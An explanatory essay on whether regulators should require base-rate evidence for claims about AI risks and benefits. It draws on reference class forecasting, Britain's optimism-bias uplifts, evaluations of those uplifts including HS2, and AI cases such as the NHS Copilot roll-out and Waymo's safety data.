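# Should regulators require base-rate evidence for claims about AI's risks and benefits?

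## What a base-rate requirement would ask for

Under a base-rate requirement, anyone who tells a regulator or public funder how safe, dangerous or useful a system is must also name a set of similar past cases and show how they turned out. Britain has had a rule of this kind for large public projects since 2003, when the Treasury told officials to adjust their estimates of cost, time and benefit using data from earlier projects (Flyvbjerg, 2006, *From Nobel Prize to project management*). The proposal would extend the idea to artificial intelligence, where licences and money depend on forecasts by companies, their critics and officials.

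One example is a supplier's claim about how much its AI system will save a public service. In October 2025 the British government announced the results of a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, among more than 30,000 staff of the National Health Service (NHS). In the press release, *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*, the head of Microsoft's British business said the assistant could "potentially save hundreds of millions of pounds every year". That estimate was based on an average saving of 43 minutes per person per day, which participants reported themselves, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025). In June 2026 the service's English arm announced Copilot for 505,000 staff, based on the same trial, in NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial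 intelligence tools*. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* valued the deployment at roughly £120 million. The claimed time savings had risen from up to 400,000 hours a month for a full roll-out in the 2025 release to millions of hours a month in the 2026 announcement.

Under a base-rate requirement, the ministry would ask how many of the last fifty buyers who were promised similar savings measured them afterwards, and what share of the promised money they saved. Neither announcement contains this information. Microsoft may well be right about Copilot, but a ministry with only the trial as evidence cannot tell whether the company's forecast is better than a typical one.

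### The argument from past outcomes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred, or how large it was, in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. For the ministry, the reference class might be fifty earlier software contracts, and the base rate would be the average share of the promised saving that buyers got.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the classic argument for starting from such figures in a report for the US Defense Department, *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), and published it in 1979. The report distinguishes singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely mostly on singular information, even when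 it is scanty and unreliable.

This habit affects plans most. A building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but with ten independent problems at 5% each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. People judge this combined chance badly by intuition. Adding extra time for delays rarely helps much, because the new estimate stays too close to the original. Kahneman and Tversky called this underestimation the planning fallacy, and noted that it often persists even when people are penalized for underestimating. Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually take, as well as what difficulties this one faces.

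Kahneman later called the two approaches the inside view (forecasting from the details of the case) and the outside view (forecasting from the record of similar cases). In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blamed over-optimistic forecasts on the inside view. People have since used "outside view" for looser kinds of reasoning too (see the glossary entry on the discussion forum LessWrong), but here it means only forecasting from the record of similar cases.

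Kahneman met the problem in the 1970s, when he led a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. After a year he asked each member how long the rest would take, and the answers ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable teams. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. Minutes before, the expert's own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The curriculum took eight more years, and nobody used it. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast a fluke that proves nothing by itself. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

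The 1977 report also gives a procedure for combining the two views. The forecaster picks a reference class, estimates its average and spread, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how well such estimates usually track outcomes, and then pulls the estimate toward the average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and past outcomes. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, which gives a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. With a ρ of zero the publisher should forecast the class average for every book, and with a ρ of one the original forecast needs no correction. The method therefore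 keeps the inside view but weights it by how well past predictions have matched outcomes.

The ministry could do the same calculation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its adviser expects the supplier to deliver 90% of the promised saving. The fifty earlier suppliers delivered 40% on average, and the adviser's past judgements correlate with results at 0.3. The forecast starts at 40% and moves 0.3 of the way towards 90%, which gives 55% of the promised saving.

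Ranges need correcting too, and for risk the range may matter more than the best guess. When people are 98% sure that a range contains the true value, the value should fall outside it 2% of the time, but Kahneman and Tversky reported that it typically does so more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters were an exception, and Kahneman and Tversky thought this was because they see the same patterns recur and soon learn what followed. Few people who make claims about AI get such regular, quick feedback.

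In the original report, Kahneman and Tversky offered their procedures as suggestions that nobody had yet evaluated systematically. They also accepted that some problems are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record, such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia. Their partial solution was to change the quantity being compared. Development projects in different technologies may be impossible to compare by cost but easy to compare by the percentage by which their costs overran. Asking what share of a promised saving was achieved, instead of how many pounds were saved, applies the same method.

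### Three figures that are not base rates

Recalls of American medical devices provide one base rate for AI risk. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched the 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared against its recall database, and found recalls for 60 of them, or 6.3%. The reference class is the cleared AI devices and the outcome is a recall. Many of the devices were new and had had little time to fail. Allowing for that, Lee and colleagues estimated that about 8% of devices have a first recall within five years.

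A baseline is the level of harm or output to expect without the AI system. For driverless cars, it is the crash rate of human drivers. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a data page from the largest American robotaxi operator, gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in the areas where its cars run, against 0.67 for the cars themselves, through June 2026. To calculate the human rate, Waymo excluded freeways, corrected for crashes not reported to the police, and reweighted the figures toward the streets its cars use most. The terms are easy to confuse, because Waymo calls this baseline a "benchmark" and Kahneman uses "baseline prediction" for a forecast drawn purely from a base rate. Unlike the baseline, a base rate for Waymo's safety claims would show how well earlier claims by makers of automated vehicles had held up.

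Marginal risk is the harm an AI system adds above the baseline. For Waymo it is negative, at about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles. The concept is used mostly in arguments about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model that only reproduces abilities already available cheaply elsewhere adds very little risk. Marginal risk depends heavily on the choice of baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found developers comparing their models variously with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each company compares its model only with the latest release, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing. Marginal risk should also be an absolute difference.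 *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of test tasks, such as the cybersecurity problems in Cybench. It measures ability under test conditions, and estimating risk takes more information. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of cybercrime from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. Experts then have to judge how far a given score would shift each of those numbers.

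A claim of low marginal risk is a forecast, and its base rate would be the share of earlier, similar claims that proved right. A company could therefore publish a high score, a careful baseline and a low estimate of marginal risk without giving a regulator any base rate.

### Where the rule could apply

The rule could apply to three kinds of decision. In licensing, a regulator decides whether a company may put a system on the market, and on what conditions. The FDA's main route for AI devices, for instance, requires no prospective testing on people, so the record of earlier devices could be important evidence there. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Either the developer or a regulator decides whether the argument justifies deploying the system for that use. In public funding, a ministry or agency decides whether a promised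 benefit justifies the spending, as NHS England did with Copilot.

### The case for the rule

The following sections test the five premises of the argument for a base-rate requirement. The rule is beneficial only if the first four are all true. The fifth concerns whether its benefit outweighs its burdens.

1. Claimants' forecasts err in a predictable direction. If errors scattered evenly around zero, knowing them would not tell a regulator which way to lean. Flyvbjerg's data on transport projects show a clear lean: rail lines cost on average 44.7% more than forecast and carried 51.4% fewer passengers. He gives two explanations. Optimism bias is the systematic tendency of forecasts to understate cost, time and risk and to overstate benefits, and strategic misrepresentation is deliberately slanting a forecast to win approval or money. Road traffic, though, came in 9.5% above forecast, so the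 direction can change with the kind of claim. For AI the premise has to cover critics who predict harm as well as companies that predict savings, and the two groups need not err the same way.

2. The record of similar cases corrects the error. Flyvbjerg cites an experiment in which students entering a college expected, on average, to outperform 84% of their peers, which is impossible. A second group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their average rating came out 20% lower. That is a real correction and a partial one, since the second group was still overconfident.

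3. A mandate gets the record used. Left to themselves, forecasters seem not to bother: among several hundred transport forecasts that Flyvbjerg and his co-workers reviewed, none started from a reference class. A law can force a number onto a form. It may not make anyone act on it. Kahneman's curriculum team heard the base rate from its own expert, argued for a few minutes and carried on. Vivid cases can also swamp the figures. *The outside view*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a 2004 experiment by Freymuth and Ronan in which people chose a treatment with a 90% success rate nine times out of ten when a happy patient's story came with it, and only 39% of the time when the story was a bad one. A supplier's pilot project can work on a ministry in much the same way.

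4. Informative similar cases exist for AI. Medical devices and robotaxis already have records. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, Ziosi and colleagues describe limited historical experience and incident databases built largely on voluntary reports, which tend to catch whatever drew public attention. Murray and colleagues turn to expert judgement for the same reason, although they point out that the absence of recent biological attacks does at least put a ceiling on that risk. Other safety-critical industries have established methods for putting probabilities on accidents, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds regulators of frontier AI left with qualitative descriptions and competing approaches.

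5. The gain outweighs the cost of wrongly refusing good systems. Pulling every forecast toward the average means almost never predicting an exceptional success, and some systems are exceptional. By Waymo's comparison, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, and a regulator who had kept them off the road until a record existed would have given up those gains while waiting for data that only driving could produce. Kahneman and Tversky anticipated the complaint. A fallible forecaster, they replied, can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others exceptional too. They thought that trade a bad one in most situations. Whether it is bad for a regulator depends on what a wrong approval costs, and a wasted software budget costs much less than a faulty diagnostic device.

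## How an optimism-bias uplift is calculated

British officials who plan a railway or a computer system add a percentage, called the uplift, to their estimate. The percentage comes from the record of earlier projects, so officials do not have to debate the inside and outside views for each new project. Calculating it takes little more than a ranked list. The hard decisions are which projects to include and which of their many estimates to compare with the final cost.

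### From past overruns to a percentage

In 2004 the Department for Transport commissioned uplifts for its own projects, and *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) explains how to derive them. An example with ten invented rail lines shows the steps.

1. The analyst chooses a class of finished projects. It has to be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough that its members really resemble the new project. Flyvbjerg found no significant difference in overruns between metros, conventional railways and high-speed lines, so he put them in one class.
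2. The analyst computes each project's overrun, which is its actual cost divided by its approved estimate, minus one. A line that a ministry approved at £200 million and built for £260 million has an overrun of 30%. Both figures are in constant prices, so general inflation does not count as an overrun.
3. The analyst puts the overruns in order. Suppose the ten lines give −10%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 35%, 50%, 80% and 130%.
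4. The funder decides what chance of an overrun it will accept, and the analyst reads off the matching figure. Five of the ten lines stayed within 20%, so 20% is the uplift for a 50% chance. Eight stayed within 50%, so 50% is the uplift for a 20% chance.
5. The analyst adds the uplift to the new estimate. A line with an estimate of £100 million gets a budget of £120 million in the first case and £150 million in the second.

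The uplift assumes that the new project is typical of its class, but project teams rarely think theirs is. Flyvbjerg noted that a team usually believes its own budget is the best available estimate, but that past data show this is true for only a few projects. He wanted planners to lower an uplift only on firm evidence, ideally from audits of finished projects, because overruns in transport had stayed high for 70 years. Even for projects already under construction, he suggested a fixed rule that reduces the uplift in proportion to spending, so a project that has spent 30% of its budget keeps 70% of its uplift.

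The real lists have weaknesses too. Flyvbjerg had cost data on 353 projects, rejected 85 for poor quality, and used the 252 remaining projects that were in Europe and North America. He suspected that managers with bad records withhold their figures and that others choose the most flattering estimate to report, so he thought his uplifts were probably too low. He didn't correct them because any correction would have been the kind of guess the method is meant to replace.

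### Why P50 and P80 budgets differ

Half of comparable projects would stay within a P50 budget, and 80% would stay within a P80 budget. The choice between them substantially changes the uplift in Flyvbjerg's 2004 figures for capital costs.

| Accepted chance of overrun | 50% (P50) | 40% | 30% | 20% (P80) | 10% (P90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 24% | 27% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 40% | 45% | 51% | 57% | 68% |
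| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 26% | 34% | 55% | 83% |

A metro line with an estimate of £300 million therefore needs £420 million for an even chance of staying within budget, £471 million for an 80% chance and £504 million for a 90% chance. Flyvbjerg's example gives £504 million as the P80 budget, but that figure uses the 68% uplift instead of the 57% one. Bridges and tunnels typically overrun much less than railways, but their worst overruns are larger, so which class looks riskier depends on which column is compared.

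The right column depends on how well the funder can absorb an overrun. Flyvbjerg recommended P50 only for funders who accept a high risk, or who pay for many projects and can use savings on one to cover overruns on another. A town that is building a single tram line and has no other source of money should budget at P80 or P90. However, a larger budget gives managers less reason to control costs if they think the whole sum is theirs to spend.

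For a funder with many projects, though, P50 is slightly too low. Flyvbjerg treated the average overrun and the P50 overrun as the same, which is true only when overruns are spread evenly around their average. In the invented list, the P50 overrun is 20% and the average is 35%, because two bad projects pull the average up. The same happens with the 355 rail projects in the Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which have a P50 overrun of 19%, an average of 30% and a P80 of 60%. A ministry that budgeted each £300 million line at the P50 figure of £357 million would end up about £33 million short per line on average.

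De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, therefore told the department to use the average when it sets contingencies. They also questioned the consultants' decision to drop the lowest and highest 5% of cases when computing that average, because extreme failures are part of the risk it is supposed to measure.

### Where the British percentages come from

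In October 2001, the minister Andrew Smith told Parliament about a study of major public projects from the previous twenty years (Hansard, 2001). The engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald was to measure their cost overruns, delays and benefit shortfalls in defence, energy, health, IT, prisons and transport. Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002) appeared the following July. It covered 50 projects costing over £40 million each, according to the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024).

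In 2003 HM Treasury built the findings into the Green Book, its manual for judging spending proposals. The accompanying *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* listed a percentage for each type of project. The Treasury also encouraged departments to collect their own data, and the transport uplifts of 2004 were one result.

The evidence for some of those uplifts was thin. Only three of the 46 rail projects were British. Flyvbjerg found no significant difference between the British and foreign lines, but he conceded that this might be because there were so few British cases. The 2020 update, by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, expanded the sample to 355 rail projects, 977 roads and 117 bridges and tunnels. For rail, the P50 uplift fell from 40% to 19%, while the P80 uplift rose slightly, from 57% to 60%. The consultants had removed contingency from the old estimates, which by itself makes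 overruns larger, so the fall in the P50 figure probably comes from the projects they added.

The update also gave figures for earlier stages of planning. In Britain a large project goes through three versions of its business case, the document used to seek approval. Between the first version and the last, the P80 overrun for rail fell from 121% to 60%, but the P50 overrun stayed at 19%. Years of planning seem to have reduced the largest overruns without improving the typical estimate. Oxford Global Projects attributed the unchanged P50 to anchoring, in which planners adjust their first figure only slightly. De Reyck and colleagues found this explanation reasonable, although their own data on British rail projects had led them to expect the P50 to change as well.

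The evidence first included benefits in 2020, measured by passenger numbers, traffic counts and similar data. On average, benefits fell 25% short of forecast for rail projects and 5% short for roads. In Flyvbjerg's earlier data, the rail shortfall was about twice as large and road traffic exceeded its forecasts, so the direction of the error on roads depended on which projects were in the data. For IT, the consultants reported the average benefit deviation as +21% in one table and −21% in another table of the same document. De Reyck and colleagues interpreted the result as projects delivering more than they had promised.

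An uplift means little unless readers know which estimate it applies to. The department's May 2024 guidance also raised the uplift for a rail project at its final business case from 4% to 30%. De Reyck and colleagues suggested that this increase reflects a change in the estimate rather than worse forecasting. The old percentage applied to an estimate that already included the cost of identified risks, where planners had calculated it, while the new percentage applies to an estimate without that cost.

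### What officials must do under the 2026 Green Book

HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* is mandatory for government departments and their agencies when they propose significant spending. Officials must explicitly adjust for optimism bias at the start of an appraisal by raising the estimated costs, lengthening the timetable and reducing the expected benefits.

Officials should base the adjustment on the average gap between what earlier appraisals forecast and what happened, using similar proposals from their own organisation or from similar organisations. If no such record exists, they can use the generic values in the Treasury's supplementary guidance. Some departments, including transport, have published their own values.

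Under the Green Book, officials "must" adjust for optimism bias, "should" base the adjustment on their own past errors, and "can" use generic figures as a fallback. This falls short of a base-rate requirement, because an official can comply by using the generic figures without looking at any earlier project.

The rule is weakest on benefits. Officials have as strong a duty to reduce benefit estimates as to raise cost estimates, but the generic table has no figures for benefits because Mott MacDonald had too little data to recommend any. HM Treasury instead tells officials to work out how far benefits could fall before the proposal stopped being worthwhile, and to ask how likely that is. The transport department does the same. The test is sensible, but unless the people making the proposal have a record to consult, they must rely on their own judgment of how likely such a fall is. This gap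 matters for AI because much of what suppliers tell ministries concerns benefits.

The Green Book also covers the appraisal of new regulations, so the same guidance applies to officials who forecast the costs and benefits of a rule on AI.

### The Treasury's £100 million example

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (June 2026) works through an imaginary scheme called Option Spruce, a non-standard civil engineering project initially estimated at £100 million. The generic uplift for that type of project is 66%, so officials add £66 million and start with a cost of £166 million.

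As the work goes on, they identify one specific risk, which would add £30 million to the cost if it happened. They find a measure that prevents it completely, for £10 million. The calculation then changes in two places:

remaining uplift = £66 million − £30 million = £36 million

project cost = £100 million + £10 million = £110 million

The total falls from £166 million to £146 million, made up of the project's £110 million cost and £36 million of contingency, an allowance for risks that remain. The government typically does not give the contingency to the project team. The department uses it to judge how much money it may need in reserve, which partly addresses Flyvbjerg's worry about generous budgets.

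The example rightly rewards officials for finding and removing real problems, but it subtracts too much unless the £30 million problem was certain to occur. The 66% is an average of past overruns, so each problem contributes to it only in proportion to how often it happened. If this one had a one-in-three chance, preventing it would lower the expected overrun by £10 million. The remaining uplift would be £56 million, and the total would still be £166 million. The Treasury offers its examples only as illustrations, but an official who copied the method could remove most of an uplift by listing enough unlikely risks and preventing them cheaply.

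The older supplementary guidance also lets officials return to the inside view. In its example, a specialist hospital estimated at £100 million starts with an uplift of 51%. Officials then score how well they have dealt with each known cause of overruns. They give themselves full marks for choosing an experienced contractor, which they count as free, and 40% for the quality of the business case. These and a few other scores cut the uplift by about a quarter, to 39%. The measures cost £890,000 and reduce the allowance by £12 million. Because officials score themselves, the reduction depends heavily on HM Treasury's requirement for "clear and tangible evidence" and independent verification beforehand. Flyvbjerg was stricter, arguing that uplifts should in general come down only when audits show that overruns have come down.

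### The generic table

The fallback figures come from Mott MacDonald's study. HM Treasury put them on its website in April 2013 as *Green Book supplementary guidance*, and its 2026 example still uses them.

| Project type | Uplift on time, lower to upper | Uplift on capital cost, lower to upper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1% to 4% | 2% to 24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2% to 39% | 4% to 51% |
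| Standard civil engineering | 1% to 20% | 3% to 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3% to 25% | 6% to 66% |
| Equipment and development | 10% to 54% | 10% to 200% |
| Outsourcing | none given | 0% to 41% (operating cost) |

The names of the two bounds are misleading. The upper bound is the average past overrun on conventionally procured projects, measured from the middle version of the business case, so many projects exceeded it. The lower bound is a target for a well-managed project by the time its contracts are signed. Officials start with an uplift at the upper bound and reduce it as they deal with the causes of overruns.

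For equipment and development, which includes software and "leading edge" projects, the range is so wide that an IT system estimated at £10 million could have a budget anywhere from £11 million to £30 million. That difference can decide whether a project goes ahead, and the figure an official chooses depends on a judgement about how well the team has managed its risks. The table therefore offers little protection against optimism, because the team's opinion of itself can change the budget more than the record of past projects does.

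The range also reflects how little data there was. Fifty projects across six types is about eight per type, fewer than the ten that Flyvbjerg normally wanted and the 20 that Oxford Global Projects treated as a minimum. In a group that small, one project with a huge overrun can shift the average a lot. Mott MacDonald did not publish the distribution of overruns, an omission Flyvbjerg complained about in 2004. Without it, an official cannot carry out the fourth step of the method and find the uplift that would give an 80% chance of staying within budget.

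Later data suggest that the 200% figure was far too high. Among the 5,303 IT projects in the 2020 update, the average overrun was 69% at the first business case and 42% at the last. De Reyck and colleagues thought that the figure might no longer be accurate, "or perhaps never was". The transport department replaced it with 69%, 50% and 42% for the three stages, while the Treasury kept it in its general table. Two British departments buying the same software could therefore apply very different uplifts while both following official guidance.

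Even a good average is a poor guide to a single IT project. At the final business case, the P50 overrun was zero and the P80 overrun was 50%, so at least half the projects came in at or below their estimate, and a minority with very large overruns produced most of the 42% average. A 42% uplift is therefore too high for the typical IT project and far too low for the ones that go wrong. It suits a ministry that buys hundreds of systems but is of little use to the buyer of one.

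In the Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), a review panel took a harsher view of uplifts in general, calling optimism-bias estimates "of little value unless they accurately differentiate between projects". It had also heard of cases where planners estimated costs from extremely outdated information. The criticism is fair, but more specific uplifts need smaller reference classes, and there are few British projects to draw on. After sixteen years of extra collection, the 2020 update had only 18 British rail projects and six British bridges and tunnels.

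The rule also applies to novel projects. The Treasury classes a building or civil engineering project as non-standard if it is innovative, mostly unique or highly complex, which raises the upper bound for civil engineering from 44% to 66%. The transport department also allows uplifts above its published figures for particularly novel schemes, and suggests creating a reference class for projects that fit none of its categories.

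## Whether mandatory uplifts made project forecasts more accurate

By 2019 Britain had finished dozens of large transport projects planned under the 2003 rule. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) used them for the most direct test of whether the rule worked. Park calls the method by its usual name, reference class forecasting, which means estimating a project's cost from the record of similar projects. The average overrun was 38% before the rule and 5% after it. Much of that improvement comes from the way Park had to make the comparison, though a smaller part is probably real.

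### Park's two comparisons

Park gathered 39 British projects that were approved after 2003, finished before 2019 and cost more than $100 million each. These were nearly all such projects with complete records in the government's database. Park compared each project's final cost with its budget at construction approval, including contingency, and corrected for inflation. British agencies keep such records for only about six years, so no files survived for the years before the rule, and Park used the 38% average from Mott MacDonald's 50 projects instead.

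The average fell further for conventionally procured projects, from 47% to 4%. It rose from 1% to 9% for privately financed projects, but there were only 11 of them in the earlier group and eight in the later one.

Costs might have become easier to predict after 2003 even without uplifts, so Park also collected data on 68 American projects from the same years. The planners of these projects had used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly totals a project's costs, each time drawing every item's cost at random from a range. American officials budget at P70, while the British transport department budgets at P50.

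| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 39 | 68 |
| Intended share within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Actual share within budget | 62% | 53% |
| Average overrun | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Median overrun | −4.8% | 0% |
| Standard deviation | 39.7 points | 27.2 points |
| Lowest and highest | −58% to +176% | −33% to +127% |

The two average overruns are only 2.4 points apart. To make the budgets comparable, Park raised the British ones to the P70 level. For a road, that means replacing an uplift of 15% with one of 27%, which makes the budget about a tenth larger. With these larger budgets, the British projects would have finished 4.7% under budget on average, and the difference from the American figure is statistically significant. For roads alone, the difference is not significant at Park's chosen threshold (p = 0.085). The adjusted budgets are also hypothetical, since no ministry set them.

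The shares of projects that stayed within budget are better evidence. American budgets were meant to be enough for 70% of projects but were enough for only 53%, a gap that chance would rarely produce. British budgets did at least as well as officials had intended, with 62% of projects staying within them against a target of 50%. A share above the target means that budgets were a little generous, though Park counts it as beating the target by 12 points. The difference may also be due to chance. If each of the 39 projects had an even chance of staying within budget, 24 or more would do so about one time in ten.

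Park had no American projects from before 2003, so the study cannot show that forecasts in both countries were equally accurate before then. The comparison therefore relies on Flyvbjerg's earlier work for the transport department, which found no significant difference between the two countries.

### How much of the fall the uplift explains

The 38% average is a poor baseline for British roads. Mott MacDonald's projects came from six sectors, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads. In the Department for Transport's 2020 data, British roads overran by 20% on average, against 26% for buildings, 39% for railways and 60% for bridges and tunnels. Switching from a mixed group to one made up mostly of roads would therefore lower the average even if forecasting methods had not changed.

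The two groups' overruns were also measured from different starting points. Mott MacDonald measured from the middle version of the business case, and Park from construction approval, when designs are further along. In the department's data, this difference matters little for British roads, which overran by 23% from the middle version and 20% from the final one, but they overran by 46% from the first version. Park's study leaves out all cost growth during planning, which Park acknowledges accounts for much of the total increase. A minister who announces a road early could therefore still be badly wrong about its cost, even if the final budget proves accurate.

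The department's figures allow a rough check on what the uplift did. The department measures overruns against the bare estimate, without contingency. Suppose the planners of Park's roads underestimated costs by as much as planners did in the department's data, then added the standard 15%. A road estimated at £100 million would have a budget of £115 million and cost £120 million, an overrun of 4.3%. That is close to the 4.7% overrun on Park's roads.

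The whole result for roads is therefore about what one would expect if estimators had learned nothing and the uplift had covered most of their usual error. This check assumes that every budget included the full uplift, and some of the department's 202 roads date from after 2003. Covering the usual error is the rule's purpose, and it is a gain for a treasury that has to find the money. But the gain is closer to 15 points than 33, and it may be smaller still because conventional estimates typically include a fixed contingency, often 10%.

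Evidence on railways points the same way. Before revising its guidance in 2016, the Department for Transport reported that rail projects had an average overrun of 7% even after uplifts and contingencies. That figure, like Park's, covers only finished projects. The department left out a group of rail schemes that were still under construction, and Park left out every cancelled or unfinished project, noting that this excluded many of the worst. Projects in serious trouble are more likely to be unfinished when a researcher collects the data, so both averages are probably too favourable.

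### Why the spread remained

The standard deviation of the British overruns, a measure of their spread around the average, was about 40 percentage points. One project finished 58% under budget, and another finished 176% over, at 2.76 times its budget. More than half of the projects came in under budget.

An uplift could hardly have changed this. If *r* is a project's overrun on its original estimate and *u* is the uplift, the overrun on the enlarged budget is:

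(1 + r) / (1 + u) − 1

Every project in the class gets the same uplift *u*, so all the overruns fall and the projects keep the same order from best to worst. The spread of overruns shrinks only by the factor by which the budgets grow. Park's adjustment to P70 moved the average British overrun from +5.3% to −4.7%, but reduced the standard deviation only from 39.7 to 35.8 points.

Which country forecast better depends on how accuracy is measured. British projects stayed within budget at a rate closer to the one officials had chosen, but the gap between budget and final cost varied less among the American projects, which had no uplifts, and American budgets were more often near the final cost. Forecasts that are accurate on average help a ministry with many projects far more than a regulator deciding whether to license one AI system.

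### A Danish megaproject and 57 dams

Themsen (2019), in *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, followed a 23.6 billion kroner Danish public project that missed its objectives although its planners had used reference class forecasting. Themsen concludes that the method does not make estimates more accurate. In this account, a network of people and tools shapes each estimate, and the same network applies the correction, so the correction cannot be independent of it.

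Themsen's study covers one project, so it is better evidence of how the method can go wrong than of how often it does. Some projects will exceed even a perfectly calibrated budget, so one case cannot show that the method fails in general.

*Reference class forecasting* (2025), a research review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, describes a study by Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022) of 57 hydropower dams financed by the World Bank and built between 1975 and 2015. The study found that using the record of past dams to estimate costs would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also many that brought a net gain. The economic performance of the Bank's dams as a whole would not have improved. These refusals are hypothetical, since all 57 dams were built.

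For example, two hypothetical dams each have an estimated cost of £100 million and benefits worth £150 million. One will cost £110 million and the other £200 million, but nobody can tell beforehand which. Their average overrun is 55%, so a forecaster who applies it puts the cost of each at £155 million and rejects both. That avoids a loss of £50 million but gives up a gain of £40 million. With slightly different numbers, applying the uplift would do net harm, even though it is exactly right on average.

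Overruns on dams are very large, averaging 96% in one study the review cites, so the uplift is also large and counts against many good projects. An uplift has little to correct where forecasts are already good. Fridgeirsson (2016) studied 110 Icelandic transport projects and saw no urgent reason for the road authority to adopt the method, because its existing forecasts worked well enough.

Several favourable studies apply uplifts to finished projects. Bayram and Al-Jibouri did this for 420 Turkish public buildings and found that the uplifted estimates were closer to the final costs. Park points out that projects in such studies already had approval and funding, so the uplift could not affect how anyone behaved. These studies are good evidence that the record of similar cases can correct a forecast, but they provide no evidence about what happens once sponsors know their forecasts will be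 corrected.

### High Speed 2

High Speed 2 (HS2), the railway under construction between London and Birmingham, is the largest British project to go wrong under the rule. Park's sample excludes it because it is unfinished. According to *What went wrong with HS2* (2025), the cost estimate for this first phase rose from £21.6 billion in 2012 to £50.5 billion in 2022, both in 2022 prices.

For much of that time the standard uplift barely constrained the estimate. The budget in the 2013 *Cost and Risk Status Report* was a P50 figure, meaning it had an even chance of being exceeded. *HS2 reveals the pervasiveness of optimism bias in government decision making* (Moran and Shreedhar, 2024) describes how officials began with the highest recommended uplift, then cut it as they identified and planned for risks. By 2020 the estimate for the main civil engineering work had risen 85%, from £5.75 billion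 to £10.67 billion, while the Treasury's highest uplift for civil engineering is 66%. According to the Department for Transport's note on rail uplifts, HS2 was by then using detailed assessments of the project's own risks instead of the note's percentages.

In 2020 the government did take the outside view. The Department for Transport's *Full Business Case High Speed 2 Phase One* (2020) started with an estimate of £35 billion and set the contingency mainly from a class of 526 projects assembled by Oxford Global Projects. At P50 the uplift was 18% of remaining spending, giving a target of £40 billion. At P75 it was 37%, giving a limit of £45 billion. The department judged it uneconomic to set aside more.

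The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, put the equivalent figure six years later at between £70.9 billion and £82.2 billion in the same 2019 prices (*High Speed Two reset*, 2026). Judging by the percentages in the business case, about £27 billion of the original estimate was still unspent in 2020. The uplift on that sum would have had to be roughly 130% to 170%, not 37%, to reach the later figure. In 2020 the department expected £1.20 of benefit for every pound of cost. It now calculates that it would have expected 30p to 40p if it had known the costs.

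A P75 budget should be exceeded a quarter of the time, so one overrun does not prove that the forecast was careless. The size of this overrun is harder to excuse, given that the department's own P80 uplift for rail is 60%.

Alexander Budzier, head of Oxford Global Projects, blames HS2's estimate rather than the uplift. In *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable?* (2026), he argues that a percentage uplift cannot correct an estimate that planners have already lowered through immature designs, exclusions and hopeful assumptions. Excluded costs gradually returned while the budget stayed the same. Budzier has an obvious interest in defending his firm's work, and his argument needs a qualification. Planners also understated the costs of many earlier projects, and the recorded overruns include the effect of that understatement. An uplift would therefore correct an understated estimate if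 the understatement were typical of the reference class. It fails when a sponsor understates costs more than usual, which is most likely on the projects that politicians want most.

### Do overruns come from bias or from error?

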